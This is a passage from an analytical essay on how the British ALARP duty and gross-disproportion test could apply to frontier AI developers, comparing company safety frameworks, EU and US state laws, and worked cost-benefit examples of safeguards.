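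Frontier AI developers would probably contest a regulator's requests more than nuclear companies do, because they compete hard and can lose customers when a safeguard delays a new model. The regulator would also have no threshold like ONR's 0.1 millisieverts for deciding when to stop asking for more, because there is no agreed way to convert a model's test results into a yearly chance of death.

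## How frontier AI developers and AI laws limit risk today

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen frontier AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

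HSE and the Seoul commitments both use the word "intolerable", but HSE defined it with numbers, while the commitments let companies set their own thresholds. A company could base them on the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model. The leading developers mainly chose capabilities.

### Capability thresholds

To set a capability threshold, a developer works out how a model could contribute to a disaster, for example by helping a terrorist make a pathogen. It then decides which abilities the model would need to do this, tests for them, and lists the safeguards required if the model has them.

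OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or can carry out the whole process without a human. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

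OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It may then run laboratory studies or bring in outside experts. It treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

A capability threshold works much like the quantity thresholds in the COMAH Regulations. A company that stores enough chlorine has to write a safety report, whether its tanks are new or rusting. The quantity identifies which sites need attention but does not measure how likely a leak is.

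OpenAI's Astra model became a test of this approach in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

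Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was therefore deciding what safeguards a Critical model needed when it already had a model that might be one. As of early December 2026, the April 2025 version appears to be the latest OpenAI has published.

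Developers are also finding it harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In a February update to its policy page, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming more difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

### How much risk each developer accepts

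A threshold determines when a developer should add safeguards, but the developer must still decide how much risk may remain once they are in place. The three leading companies describe that level of risk in different words.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Version 2.2 (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the promise to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what other developers did.

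Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that other developers already create.

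Anthropic's test differs from both parts of the British framework. HSE would rule out an intolerable risk whatever the benefits, but under Anthropic's test a large enough benefit could in principle justify any risk. The ALARP duty also applies to each precaution separately, whereas a model with large enough benefits could pass Anthropic's test even if the company had left out a cheap safeguard.

Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives its main conclusions in words. For example, it calls the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, "low". It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice "very unlikely". Anthropic may have numerical estimates behind these words, but its policy does not set a probability they must stay below.

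Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A promise to "minimize" the risk would be very strict, but "sufficiently" weakens it, and OpenAI does not say how small the risk must be.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The board may reverse that decision. The advisory group cannot block a release by withholding its advice.

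In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. The framework says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" unless it adds enough safeguards. The company sorts models into three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and allows a safety margin when it judges what is acceptable. It estimates the probability of harm for these risks but does not publish a maximum. It has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

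Google DeepMind uses similar language. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, treats safeguards against misuse as adequate if they reduce the added likelihood of severe harm to an "acceptable level". The company's own governance bodies review the safety case and decide whether the safeguards meet that standard.

The policies are much less clear about cost. Google DeepMind wrote of balancing safeguards against innovation and access when it introduced its framework in 2024, but it did not say how much weight each should get. OpenAI asks its advisory group to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Anthropic commits to trying to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so for about the same effort or less, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic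 states when cost would justify refusing a safeguard.

British law lets a company refuse a safety measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, but the company has to prove the disproportion. A developer whose policy does not say whether cost can justify refusing a safeguard can turn down an expensive one without recording the price or the reason. The policy could still look stricter than British law because it states no exception for cost.

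Developers do sometimes accept large costs to reduce risk. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). But an outsider could not tell from the *Preparedness Framework* whether 20% was the most the company should accept, or whether 40% would have been reasonable for better monitoring.

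### The assessment of twelve frameworks

Other developers are no more precise about how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, taken from established practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises its decisions. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, published a score and their reasons for each company on each criterion.

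The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying one another. They had the least to copy in analysing and evaluating risk, where the best practices combined would have scored only 39%.

Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues wanted each developer to state the most risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and to show that its capability thresholds and safeguards would keep the risk below that level. Instead, they found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified.

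These scores measure developers' documents rather than their conduct. The researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has written down, that they checked only whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and that scoring involves judgement. Under the benchmark they used, a developer should set its own risk tolerance. In British nuclear power, the regulator publishes the risk levels, and the 1974 Act contains none. The low scores are therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot tell how much risk a developer accepts, but weaker evidence that the developer is careless.

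Anthropic and OpenAI have both published new documents since the assessment. Anthropic's is more open about its reasoning, because the company has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. But Anthropic has moved further from what Stelling and colleagues wanted on risk tolerance, since it no longer promises unilaterally to keep risk below an acceptable level.

### European law

Unlike these voluntary policies, the European Union's AI Act imposes a legal duty to reduce risk. Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models, to assess and mitigate that risk, but it does not specify how far they must reduce it.

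The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They must explain how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may add estimates of risk, and must allow a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model.

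OpenAI's three tiers follow this pattern. The weakness is that the company both sets the tiers and judges its own model against them. European officials can challenge the result, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But there is no agreed numerical limit on risk, so an official who thought a company had accepted too much would have to argue that its reasoning was poor.

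Article 9 of the Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than to general-purpose models as such. In drafting it, lawmakers had to choose between a duty to do everything possible and a duty to do what is reasonable. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The European Parliament proposed instead that the remaining risk should be "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

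The legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino supported the Parliament in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). They argued that "as far as possible" was unworkable, at least if courts read it narrowly. A developer can nearly always run one more test or remove one more feature, so the rule would set no sensible stopping point. It would also hide the value judgement involved in deciding that a risk is low enough. Under a reasonableness test, a provider would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it, as courts do in negligence cases. The provider would then have to defend the result openly.

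The obvious objection is that a company will judge its own decisions reasonable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino answered that the judgement needs public legitimacy, with detailed guidance from regulators and a real say for the people affected. HSE made a similar argument for its own framework and had stronger grounds, because it had consulted the public and published its criteria.

The final text is a compromise that requires providers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" and to ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The duty to reduce risks no longer includes the word "reasonably", although another paragraph limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users information. "Technically feasible" resembles the old British duty to take every "practicable" precaution, whatever it cost. A court might read it less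 strictly, because the Act also aims for proportionate rules. The European Court's 2007 ruling on the British wording did not settle how much "reasonably" weakens a duty of safety.

### State laws in America

American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a breach of the company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a breach.

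This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because prosecutors can test a specific promise, such as keeping the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 100,000, much more easily than a promise to keep the risk "acceptable". The law does stop a company from publishing a clear commitment and then quietly ignoring it, which previously risked little more than the company's reputation.

California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. HSE's limit for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency, whereas SB 53 specifies only the size of the disaster.

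New York came closer to imposing a duty to limit risk. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court applying that test could have asked which safeguards the developer had turned down and what they would have cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. California's legislature had passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required reasonable care to prevent such harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

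What remains of the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

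| Law | Must the company reduce risk? | How much risk may remain? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Yes | What the company judges acceptable, subject to challenge by officials |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | Yes, as far as technically feasible | What is "judged to be acceptable" |
| California, SB 53 | Only as far as its own framework commits it to | The law sets no level |
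| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No general duty; it must publish and report | The law sets no level |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No general duty; it must publish, report and pay for audits | The law sets no level |

### The proposal to limit capability

In late November 2026 the leading developers began to propose firmer limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted risk assessments, testing, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The company's policy lets it pause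 or resume whenever it thinks fit.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day, 30 November. It had promised one in its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper mainly about cybersecurity. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer could go beyond each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time.

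Any such agreement needs a way to measure a model's ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below a set figure.

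Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A company could then make its model much better at hacking, for example, without improving its perplexity.

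Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not measure its risk. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to make a weapon, and without safeguards 1 in 100 would succeed, or ten a year. If the developer's safeguards stop 90% of those ten, one person a year still succeeds. If they stop 99.9%, the expected rate is one success in a hundred years. The risk differs by a factor of a hundred, although the model's capability is the same. The risk would also change if thieves stole the model and ran it without safeguards, or if ten times as many people tried.

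A capability limit could still be useful. HSE can set limits on chemicals in workplace air without estimating the probability of harm, because experts agree on what to measure and know that less exposure is safer. A model below some level of ability may be unable to cause certain disasters, whatever its developer does. Kaplan's objections suggest that perplexity is not yet a good enough measure for setting such a limit.

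Above that level, OpenAI's proposal would work more like the hold points in a nuclear project, where the operator has to satisfy ONR before continuing. ONR's inspectors can compare a reactor with published risk levels and with decades of good practice. A reviewer deciding whether a developer's safeguards were "adequate" would have neither, and could approve a risk that another reviewer would refuse.

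## What the duty would require of a frontier AI developer

The ALARP duty applies to one safeguard at a time, so a reviewer could assess each one without first deciding whether a developer's safeguards were adequate overall. But before applying the gross disproportion test to a frontier model, the reviewer would need to know who owes the duty, which harms count and when the duty begins.

### Who would owe the duty

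According to HSE, the central principle of health and safety law is that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. Several organisations may together create the risk from frontier AI. A developer trains the model, and a hospital or bank may build it into its own service. Someone may also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which lets anyone with enough computing power run a copy.

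British law can put the duty on all of these organisations at once. In *Chargot*, the jury convicted both the employer and the principal contractor over the same death. Each organisation would answer for what it controls. The developer chooses the training data and tests the model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also watch for misuse and cut off a customer. The hospital decides which patients the model advises on and who checks the advice.

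A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its control over the model, because it cannot monitor the copies or take them back. It would therefore have to take every reasonably practicable measure before release, and the obvious one to consider is keeping the weights private. A company that later removed the safeguards and republished the model would owe the duty for the risk it added.

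Sharing the duty can also leave gaps, as it did with train protection after privatisation. A developer might argue that its customers should screen their own users, while customers might argue that only the developer can do it properly. Regulations would probably have to assign some measures to one party, as they did for TPWS.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a named "risk owner" inside the company for each risk, along with board oversight and an independent audit. This would help an inspector find out who had refused a safeguard and why, but the company would still carry the legal duty.

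### Which harms would count

The 1974 Act protects people's health and safety. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen or helps a hacker disable a hospital could endanger both. The duty would not cover election interference or purely financial loss, although OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes economic damage.

In another respect the duty would reach further than developers' own policies. OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, whereas under the Act a material risk to one person is enough. A developer would have to consider the risk that a chatbot could encourage a suicidal user, as well as the risk that it could help someone kill thousands of people.

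Feakins and colleagues point out that a high threshold can be awkward. A model might learn a goal slightly different from the one its developer intended, and they ask whether this fault becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or when someone could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, and who should decide. Under the British approach, the developer would record the fault as a hazard anyway, which avoids some of this difficulty. The likely harm would then affect how much the developer had to spend on fixing it.

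### From training to release

The duty would begin before release, because some of the best precautions are available only early on. A developer that wants to keep dangerous biology out of a model can filter the training data, but if it waits until the model is trained, it may have to retrain from scratch. After training, the company's staff may use the model for months before any customer does. During that time someone could steal it, or it could do damage on the company's own computers.

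The duty would be difficult to apply because a developer starting a training run does not know everything the model will be able to do, whereas an engineer designing a chlorine tank knows what it will hold. According to *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), the generality of frontier models makes it harder to produce concrete safety evidence before deployment, when such evidence is most useful.

Campos and colleagues show that much of the work can still happen early. Before the final training run, a developer can map how a model might contribute to a disaster, decide which test results would call for stronger safeguards, and predict which safeguards it will need. After the run, the developer still has to measure the finished model and search for unexpected dangers. If the safeguards then fall short, Campos and colleagues would have the developer pause development.

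The duty would continue after release. A newly discovered way around a model's refusals would be like new evidence that a chemical is more toxic than people thought, and the developer would have to review its precautions.

### What the list of measures would contain

A developer could organise its list in the same order of preference as a chemical company, starting with removal of the hazard.

| Type of measure | Example for a frontier model | Latest time to decide |
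|---|---|---|
| Remove or shrink the hazard | Do not build the model, or filter dangerous material out of its training data | Before training |
| Prevent misuse | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests, check who customers are, keep the weights private | Before release |
| Stop misuse early | Monitor use and suspend suspicious accounts | Before release, then continuously |
| Limit the harm | Give software companies time to fix flaws that the model can find | Before release |

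Not building the model belongs on the list because it is the only measure certain to remove the model's hazard. The gross disproportion test would rarely require it, since the developer would sacrifice everything it expects to earn from the model. In other industries, HSE would normally stop an activity altogether by finding the risk intolerable. But a developer that had to list the option would at least have to state what it thought the model was worth and how much risk it was accepting in return.

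Delay is a smaller sacrifice, so the test could require it more often. A developer might wait three months for a better monitoring system, or release the model to a few hundred vetted customers first. Under HSE's rule on delayed oil production, the developer should not count income that arrives three months late as part of the sacrifice, but it could count customers permanently lost to competitors.

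Developers would probably also want to count the public benefits that a delay postpones, such as medical discoveries. ORR's rule on passengers' inconvenience suggests they could not. A court might be more sympathetic to a specific loss caused by the delay, but a general claim that AI will cure diseases would not be enough.

### Does section 3 already apply?

Section 3 of the 1974 Act, which protects people other than a company's employees, applies whatever technology the company uses. HSE describes health and safety law generally as "applicable regardless of the technology being used".

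HSE's public position nevertheless concentrates on workplaces. In September 2025 HSE wrote that it "expects" a risk assessment for uses of AI that affect health and safety. It issued a new statement in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). HSE now says, more firmly, that legislation requires the assessment, but it refers only to AI that affects *workplace* health and safety. Employers must also put controls in place to reduce the risk, including the risk from cyberattacks, so far as is reasonably practicable.

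A factory that lets an AI system control a robot arm is plainly covered. HSE also regulates AI in the design and supply of workplace machinery, and mentions a wider role in protecting "people and places", but it does not mention frontier developers or section 3. Its research has a similar focus. A study of about 250 cases identified four main uses: maintenance, safety management, equipment control and worker monitoring, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*.

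HSE's statement cannot narrow the Act, so a developer could still be prosecuted under section 3. The case for applying the section is fairly strong when the company works in Britain, as Google DeepMind does from its London headquarters. Training and releasing models is that company's business, the people at risk do not have to be at work, and prosecutors would not have to wait for a disaster.

The developer's best reply would be that the danger is created by a terrorist who misuses the model, not by the developer. That might persuade a court if the misuse was unforeseeable. The argument is weaker when the developer's own safety framework describes the misuse in detail and lists safeguards against it, because the framework is evidence that the developer foresaw the misuse.

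Geography is a bigger obstacle, because a developer may train its model in one country, run it in another and sell access to British users online. Prosecutors would have to show that the Act covered the part of the business that exposed people to risk, and a company with only a sales office in London would have a good argument that it did not.

Section 3 probably reaches a developer that builds or runs its models in Britain, but relying on that would be risky until a court or Parliament confirms it. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI, which would be a natural place to state its view on this question.

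### The Ministry of Defence's rules

The UK Ministry of Defence already applies the duty to AI. Its *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers systems from image recognition on surveillance aircraft to language models used in human resources, but excludes ordinary office tools when the risk from their output is low.

JSP 936 sends teams with safety-related AI to the Ministry of Defence's general safety rules, which use the term ALARP, though JSP 936 itself does not. The ministry's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024) applies the gross disproportion test and also requires the risk to be tolerable, because a risk can be ALARP and still be high. Anyone planning a major software change must assess the risk first. The ministry revised another part of JSP 815 in September 2026, so these details may change.

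For example, a team that wants an AI system to pick out vehicles in drone footage has to assess the safety risks early and may need to collect evidence from the first stages of development. If the AI component carries a major risk, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get senior agreement. If severe harm occurs later, the ministry must halt the system safely until it can manage the risk. In some applications, the AI's behaviour will be too uncertain, and then AI "must not be adopted".

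When AI takes over a decision from a person, a team may be able to argue that the system is no riskier than the person was. That is useful evidence, but it would not by itself satisfy the ALARP duty. If a cheap check would make the system much safer than the person, the team should add it.

The ministry also requires its suppliers to show that they are competent and, if they build on someone else's software, to explain why it does not undermine confidence in the result. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that the Defence AI Centre's 2026 handbook puts this into practice with "model cards", which record each model's purpose, performance and limitations, and "system cards", which do the same for the whole system. A supplier that builds on a frontier model may have to ask the model's developer for evidence that no one else has.

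This precedent shows that a large organisation can write the duty into its rules for AI, but it provides little evidence yet of how well the rules work. The ministry called JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. The ministry also has an advantage over frontier developers because it can define where a system will operate and test it for those conditions, whereas a developer sells one model to millions of people who will use it in ways nobody has listed.

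### Reasons recorded from the design stage

Feakins and colleagues want to bring ALARP into safety cases for frontier AI. They would have the developer keep a record from the first design decisions until it retires the model. In that record, the developer would list the hazards and explain which ones it removed, how it reduced the others, and why it accepted the remaining risk.

Their example is a model that might help someone make a weapon. The dangerous knowledge comes from the training data, and there is too much data for the developer to remove all of that knowledge. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then accepts the remaining risk or spends more to reduce it. The training may also make the model more inclined to flatter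 its users, and the risk owner has to accept or reduce that risk too.

This would be much more useful to an inspector than a set of test results. If the developer had considered stricter filtering of the data and rejected it, the inspector could read why. But the example gives no costs, and without them nobody can tell whether stricter filtering would have been grossly disproportionate. Feakins and colleagues also suggest that ALARP helps when a harm is so large that its severity seems infinite. The arithmetic suggests otherwise, since an infinite harm would outweigh the cost of any precaution.

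An earlier proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), put more weight on the decision to release, with deployment as its main example. The developer would argue that the model was safe enough, a reviewer would check the argument, and the company's leaders or a regulator would decide. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue mostly that a model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

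The two proposals are closer than Feakins and colleagues' criticism suggests. Buhl and colleagues also advised developers to start drafting the safety case during development, use the draft to choose safeguards such as data filtering, and update it after release. The two groups disagree about what deserves most attention. Feakins and colleagues' emphasis suits the ALARP duty better, because some of the best options for reducing risk are no longer available by release.

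Buhl and colleagues give a more specific illustration of how safe is safe enough, in which a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is at least 1 in 10 million. They also describe how other industries have a middle region where risks must be ALARP. Extending the lines in HSE's withdrawn COMAH guidance to 1,000 deaths gives a middle region from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 10 million a year. By the illustration's standard, every risk that HSE would have called tolerable at a chemical works would therefore be unacceptable. Nobody can yet measure a model's risk that finely, and Buhl and colleagues expected developers to begin with substitutes such as capability thresholds.

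### A method for narrower models

Engineers can already do most of the calculation for a model with one job. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, three of whom have posts at HSE, define model risk in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) as the expected cost of a model's wrong or unhelpful outputs. To calculate it, the company lists the situations the model could face and the outputs it could give in each, multiplies the probability of each combination by its cost, and adds up the results.

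They tried this on a model for finding defects in X-ray images of welds. The company could have an inspector check every image, rely on the model alone, or use a hybrid in which an inspector checks only the images where the model reports a serious defect. They assumed the inspector never makes a mistake.

The hybrid costs about £44 on average for a sound weld, compared with £350 for the inspector. It costs more than the inspector for a cracked weld (£3,441 compared with £1,350), mainly because the model sometimes passes one that later fails. If the defects are evenly split between three types, the hybrid is cheaper overall only when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

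The model found the defect in all 60 test welds where the metal had not penetrated deeply enough. Di Francesco and colleagues still estimate a roughly 1 in 64 chance that it would call such a weld sound, because 60 successes cannot rule out an occasional miss. A frontier developer whose model refuses 60 dangerous requests in a row should likewise allow for some chance that it will comply with the next one.

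They then calculated that testing on 100 more images of welds with that defect would be worth at most £5,107. They treat the risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. This is a disproportion factor of 1, so the British test as HSE applies it could require more testing.

Di Francesco and colleagues think the approach applies wherever a model informs decisions with serious consequences. It could suit a hospital that uses a frontier model to read one kind of scan, but it suits the model's developer less well because it needs a list of situations and a probability for each. The researchers could test the weld model on 246 images with known answers, but no such set exists for every way a criminal might misuse a general-purpose model.

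### An invented example

In this invented example, nobody has ruled the risk intolerable. A developer believes there is a 2 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use its model to cause a disaster. A safeguard costing £50 million a year would halve that chance. The calculation values each death prevented at £2 million, a little below the figure British companies use now, and applies a disproportion factor of 10.

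If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, the safeguard prevents an average of one death a year, which is worth £2 million. The developer need not spend more than ten times that, £20 million, so it may refuse the safeguard. If the disaster would kill a million, the safeguard prevents an average of 100 deaths a year, worth £200 million, and the developer must adopt it even at a factor of 1.

The table shows what happens when the probability changes as well.

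| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Deaths in the disaster | Yearly benefit | Spending limit at a factor of 10 | The £50 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 10,000 | £20 million | £200 million | Must adopt |
| 2 in 10,000 | 10,000 | £2 million | £20 million | May refuse |
| 2 in 100,000 | 10,000 | £200,000 | £2 million | May refuse |
| 2 in 10,000 | 1 million | £200 million | £2 billion | Must adopt |
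| 2 in 100,000 | 1 million | £20 million | £200 million | Must adopt |
| 2 in 1 million | 1 million | £2 million | £20 million | May refuse |

At a factor of 10, the developer must adopt the safeguard if it prevents more than 2.5 deaths a year on average. The probability and the death toll affect that average equally, so the decision depends more on whichever is less certain. The developer should know the cost fairly well, and the disproportion factors people argue for are mostly between 1 and 10. Estimates of the probability could easily differ by a factor of 100, because no such disaster has happened and nobody can count near misses as the railway counted red signals. The death toll may be almost as uncertain.

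A small error in the estimated chance is enough to reverse the refusal in the 10,000-death case. If the true chance is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 5,000, the spending limit rises to £50 million. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the measure would have to cost at least £60 million to justify refusal under HSE's sensitivity test, so the developer's refusal would not persuade HSE. In the million-death case, the developer could refuse only if it had overestimated the chance by a factor of at least 40.

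Section 40 reverses the burden of proof, so this uncertainty counts against the developer. But in practice the developer also produces the estimate. If it told an inspector that the chance was 2 in a million, the inspector might suspect the figure was too low but have no better one to offer.

The duty is more likely to require cheap measures. Suppose a simpler version of the safeguard costs £5 million a year and cuts the chance by a quarter. In the 10,000-death case it prevents an average of half a death a year, so the spending limit is £10 million. The simpler version costs less than that, so the developer would have to adopt it, even though it could refuse the full safeguard.

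The same arithmetic applies to delay. Suppose the developer wants to release the model now, but the full safeguard will not be ready for three months. Going without it for that long adds a 1 in 40,000 chance of the disaster. If the disaster would kill a million people, the developer would have to wait unless the delay cost more than £500 million. If it would kill 10,000, the developer could release the model now if waiting cost more than £5 million, which a large developer might lose in a day.

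## What is lost without an agreed maximum risk

Suppose the developer in the million-death case adopts the £50 million safeguard, and every further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. The developer has then met the ALARP duty, even though there is still a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use the model to kill a million people. If HSE's line for large accidents were extended to a million deaths, it would allow such a disaster only once in 100 million years, so the remaining risk would be 10,000 times too high. Under the tolerability framework, a regulator could forbid the model only by finding the risk intolerable, and nobody has agreed what level of risk is intolerable for AI.

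### The case for doing without a ceiling

Employers had to obey the duty for decades before HSE published any limits. The judges in *Edwards* decided against the Board without needing a limit on how many deaths a coal mine may cause.

Few cases since then have been decided on the numbers either. HSE wrote in 2001 that legislation, codes and good practice often spell out or imply what is tolerable in a given case, so nobody needs to set an explicit boundary. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares how several dangerous industries decide what is safe enough. Government agencies usually define the acceptable level of risk, but numerical thresholds play a smaller part in British nuclear power because each operator has to show that its own plant's risks are ALARP.

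A reviewer can also rank safeguards without knowing the total risk. Suppose one safeguard costs £10 million and stops half of all attempts to misuse a model, while another costs £30 million and stops a third. The first is four and a half times better value, whether the underlying chance of disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. It gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example of a hazard where severity matters more than probability. A regulator could treat the theft of a model's weights the same way, by assuming that thieves will succeed and asking what they could then do.

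These are good reasons to apply the duty before anyone agrees on a number. But a ranking only shows which safeguard to buy first. The size of the risk affects both whether the developer must also buy the £30 million safeguard and whether it should be running the model at all.

### What the duty permits on its own

Without a ceiling, the ALARP duty permits any level of risk, provided that reducing it further would cost enough. Suppose withdrawing a model would cost its developer £20 billion a year, and no lesser measure would make the model safer. If preventing a death is worth £2.5 million and the disproportion factor is 10, the developer has to withdraw the model only if doing so would prevent more than 800 deaths a year on average. If withdrawal would cost twice as much, the developer could impose twice the risk. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is equivalent to an average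 of 0.01 deaths a year.

A company reaches ALARP sooner for a hazard that nobody knows how to control than for one that engineers understand, because there is less it could do. The intolerable band corrects this. If HSE can find no reasonable control that it is confident would work in practice, it treats the risk as unacceptable and considers a ban.

HSE also believes that society rejects some risks because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". A cost-benefit comparison cannot rule out a risk on those grounds, because any finite harm counts for little in the comparison if it is unlikely enough.

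The framework leaves politicians to decide first whether an activity's benefits justify its risks. When HSE wrote about nuclear power, it considered which safeguards the power stations should have and how operators should use them, and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. An ALARP argument therefore assumes that someone with authority has already decided the activity is worth having. Frontier AI developers mostly make that decision about their models themselves.

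### When the disaster could kill everyone

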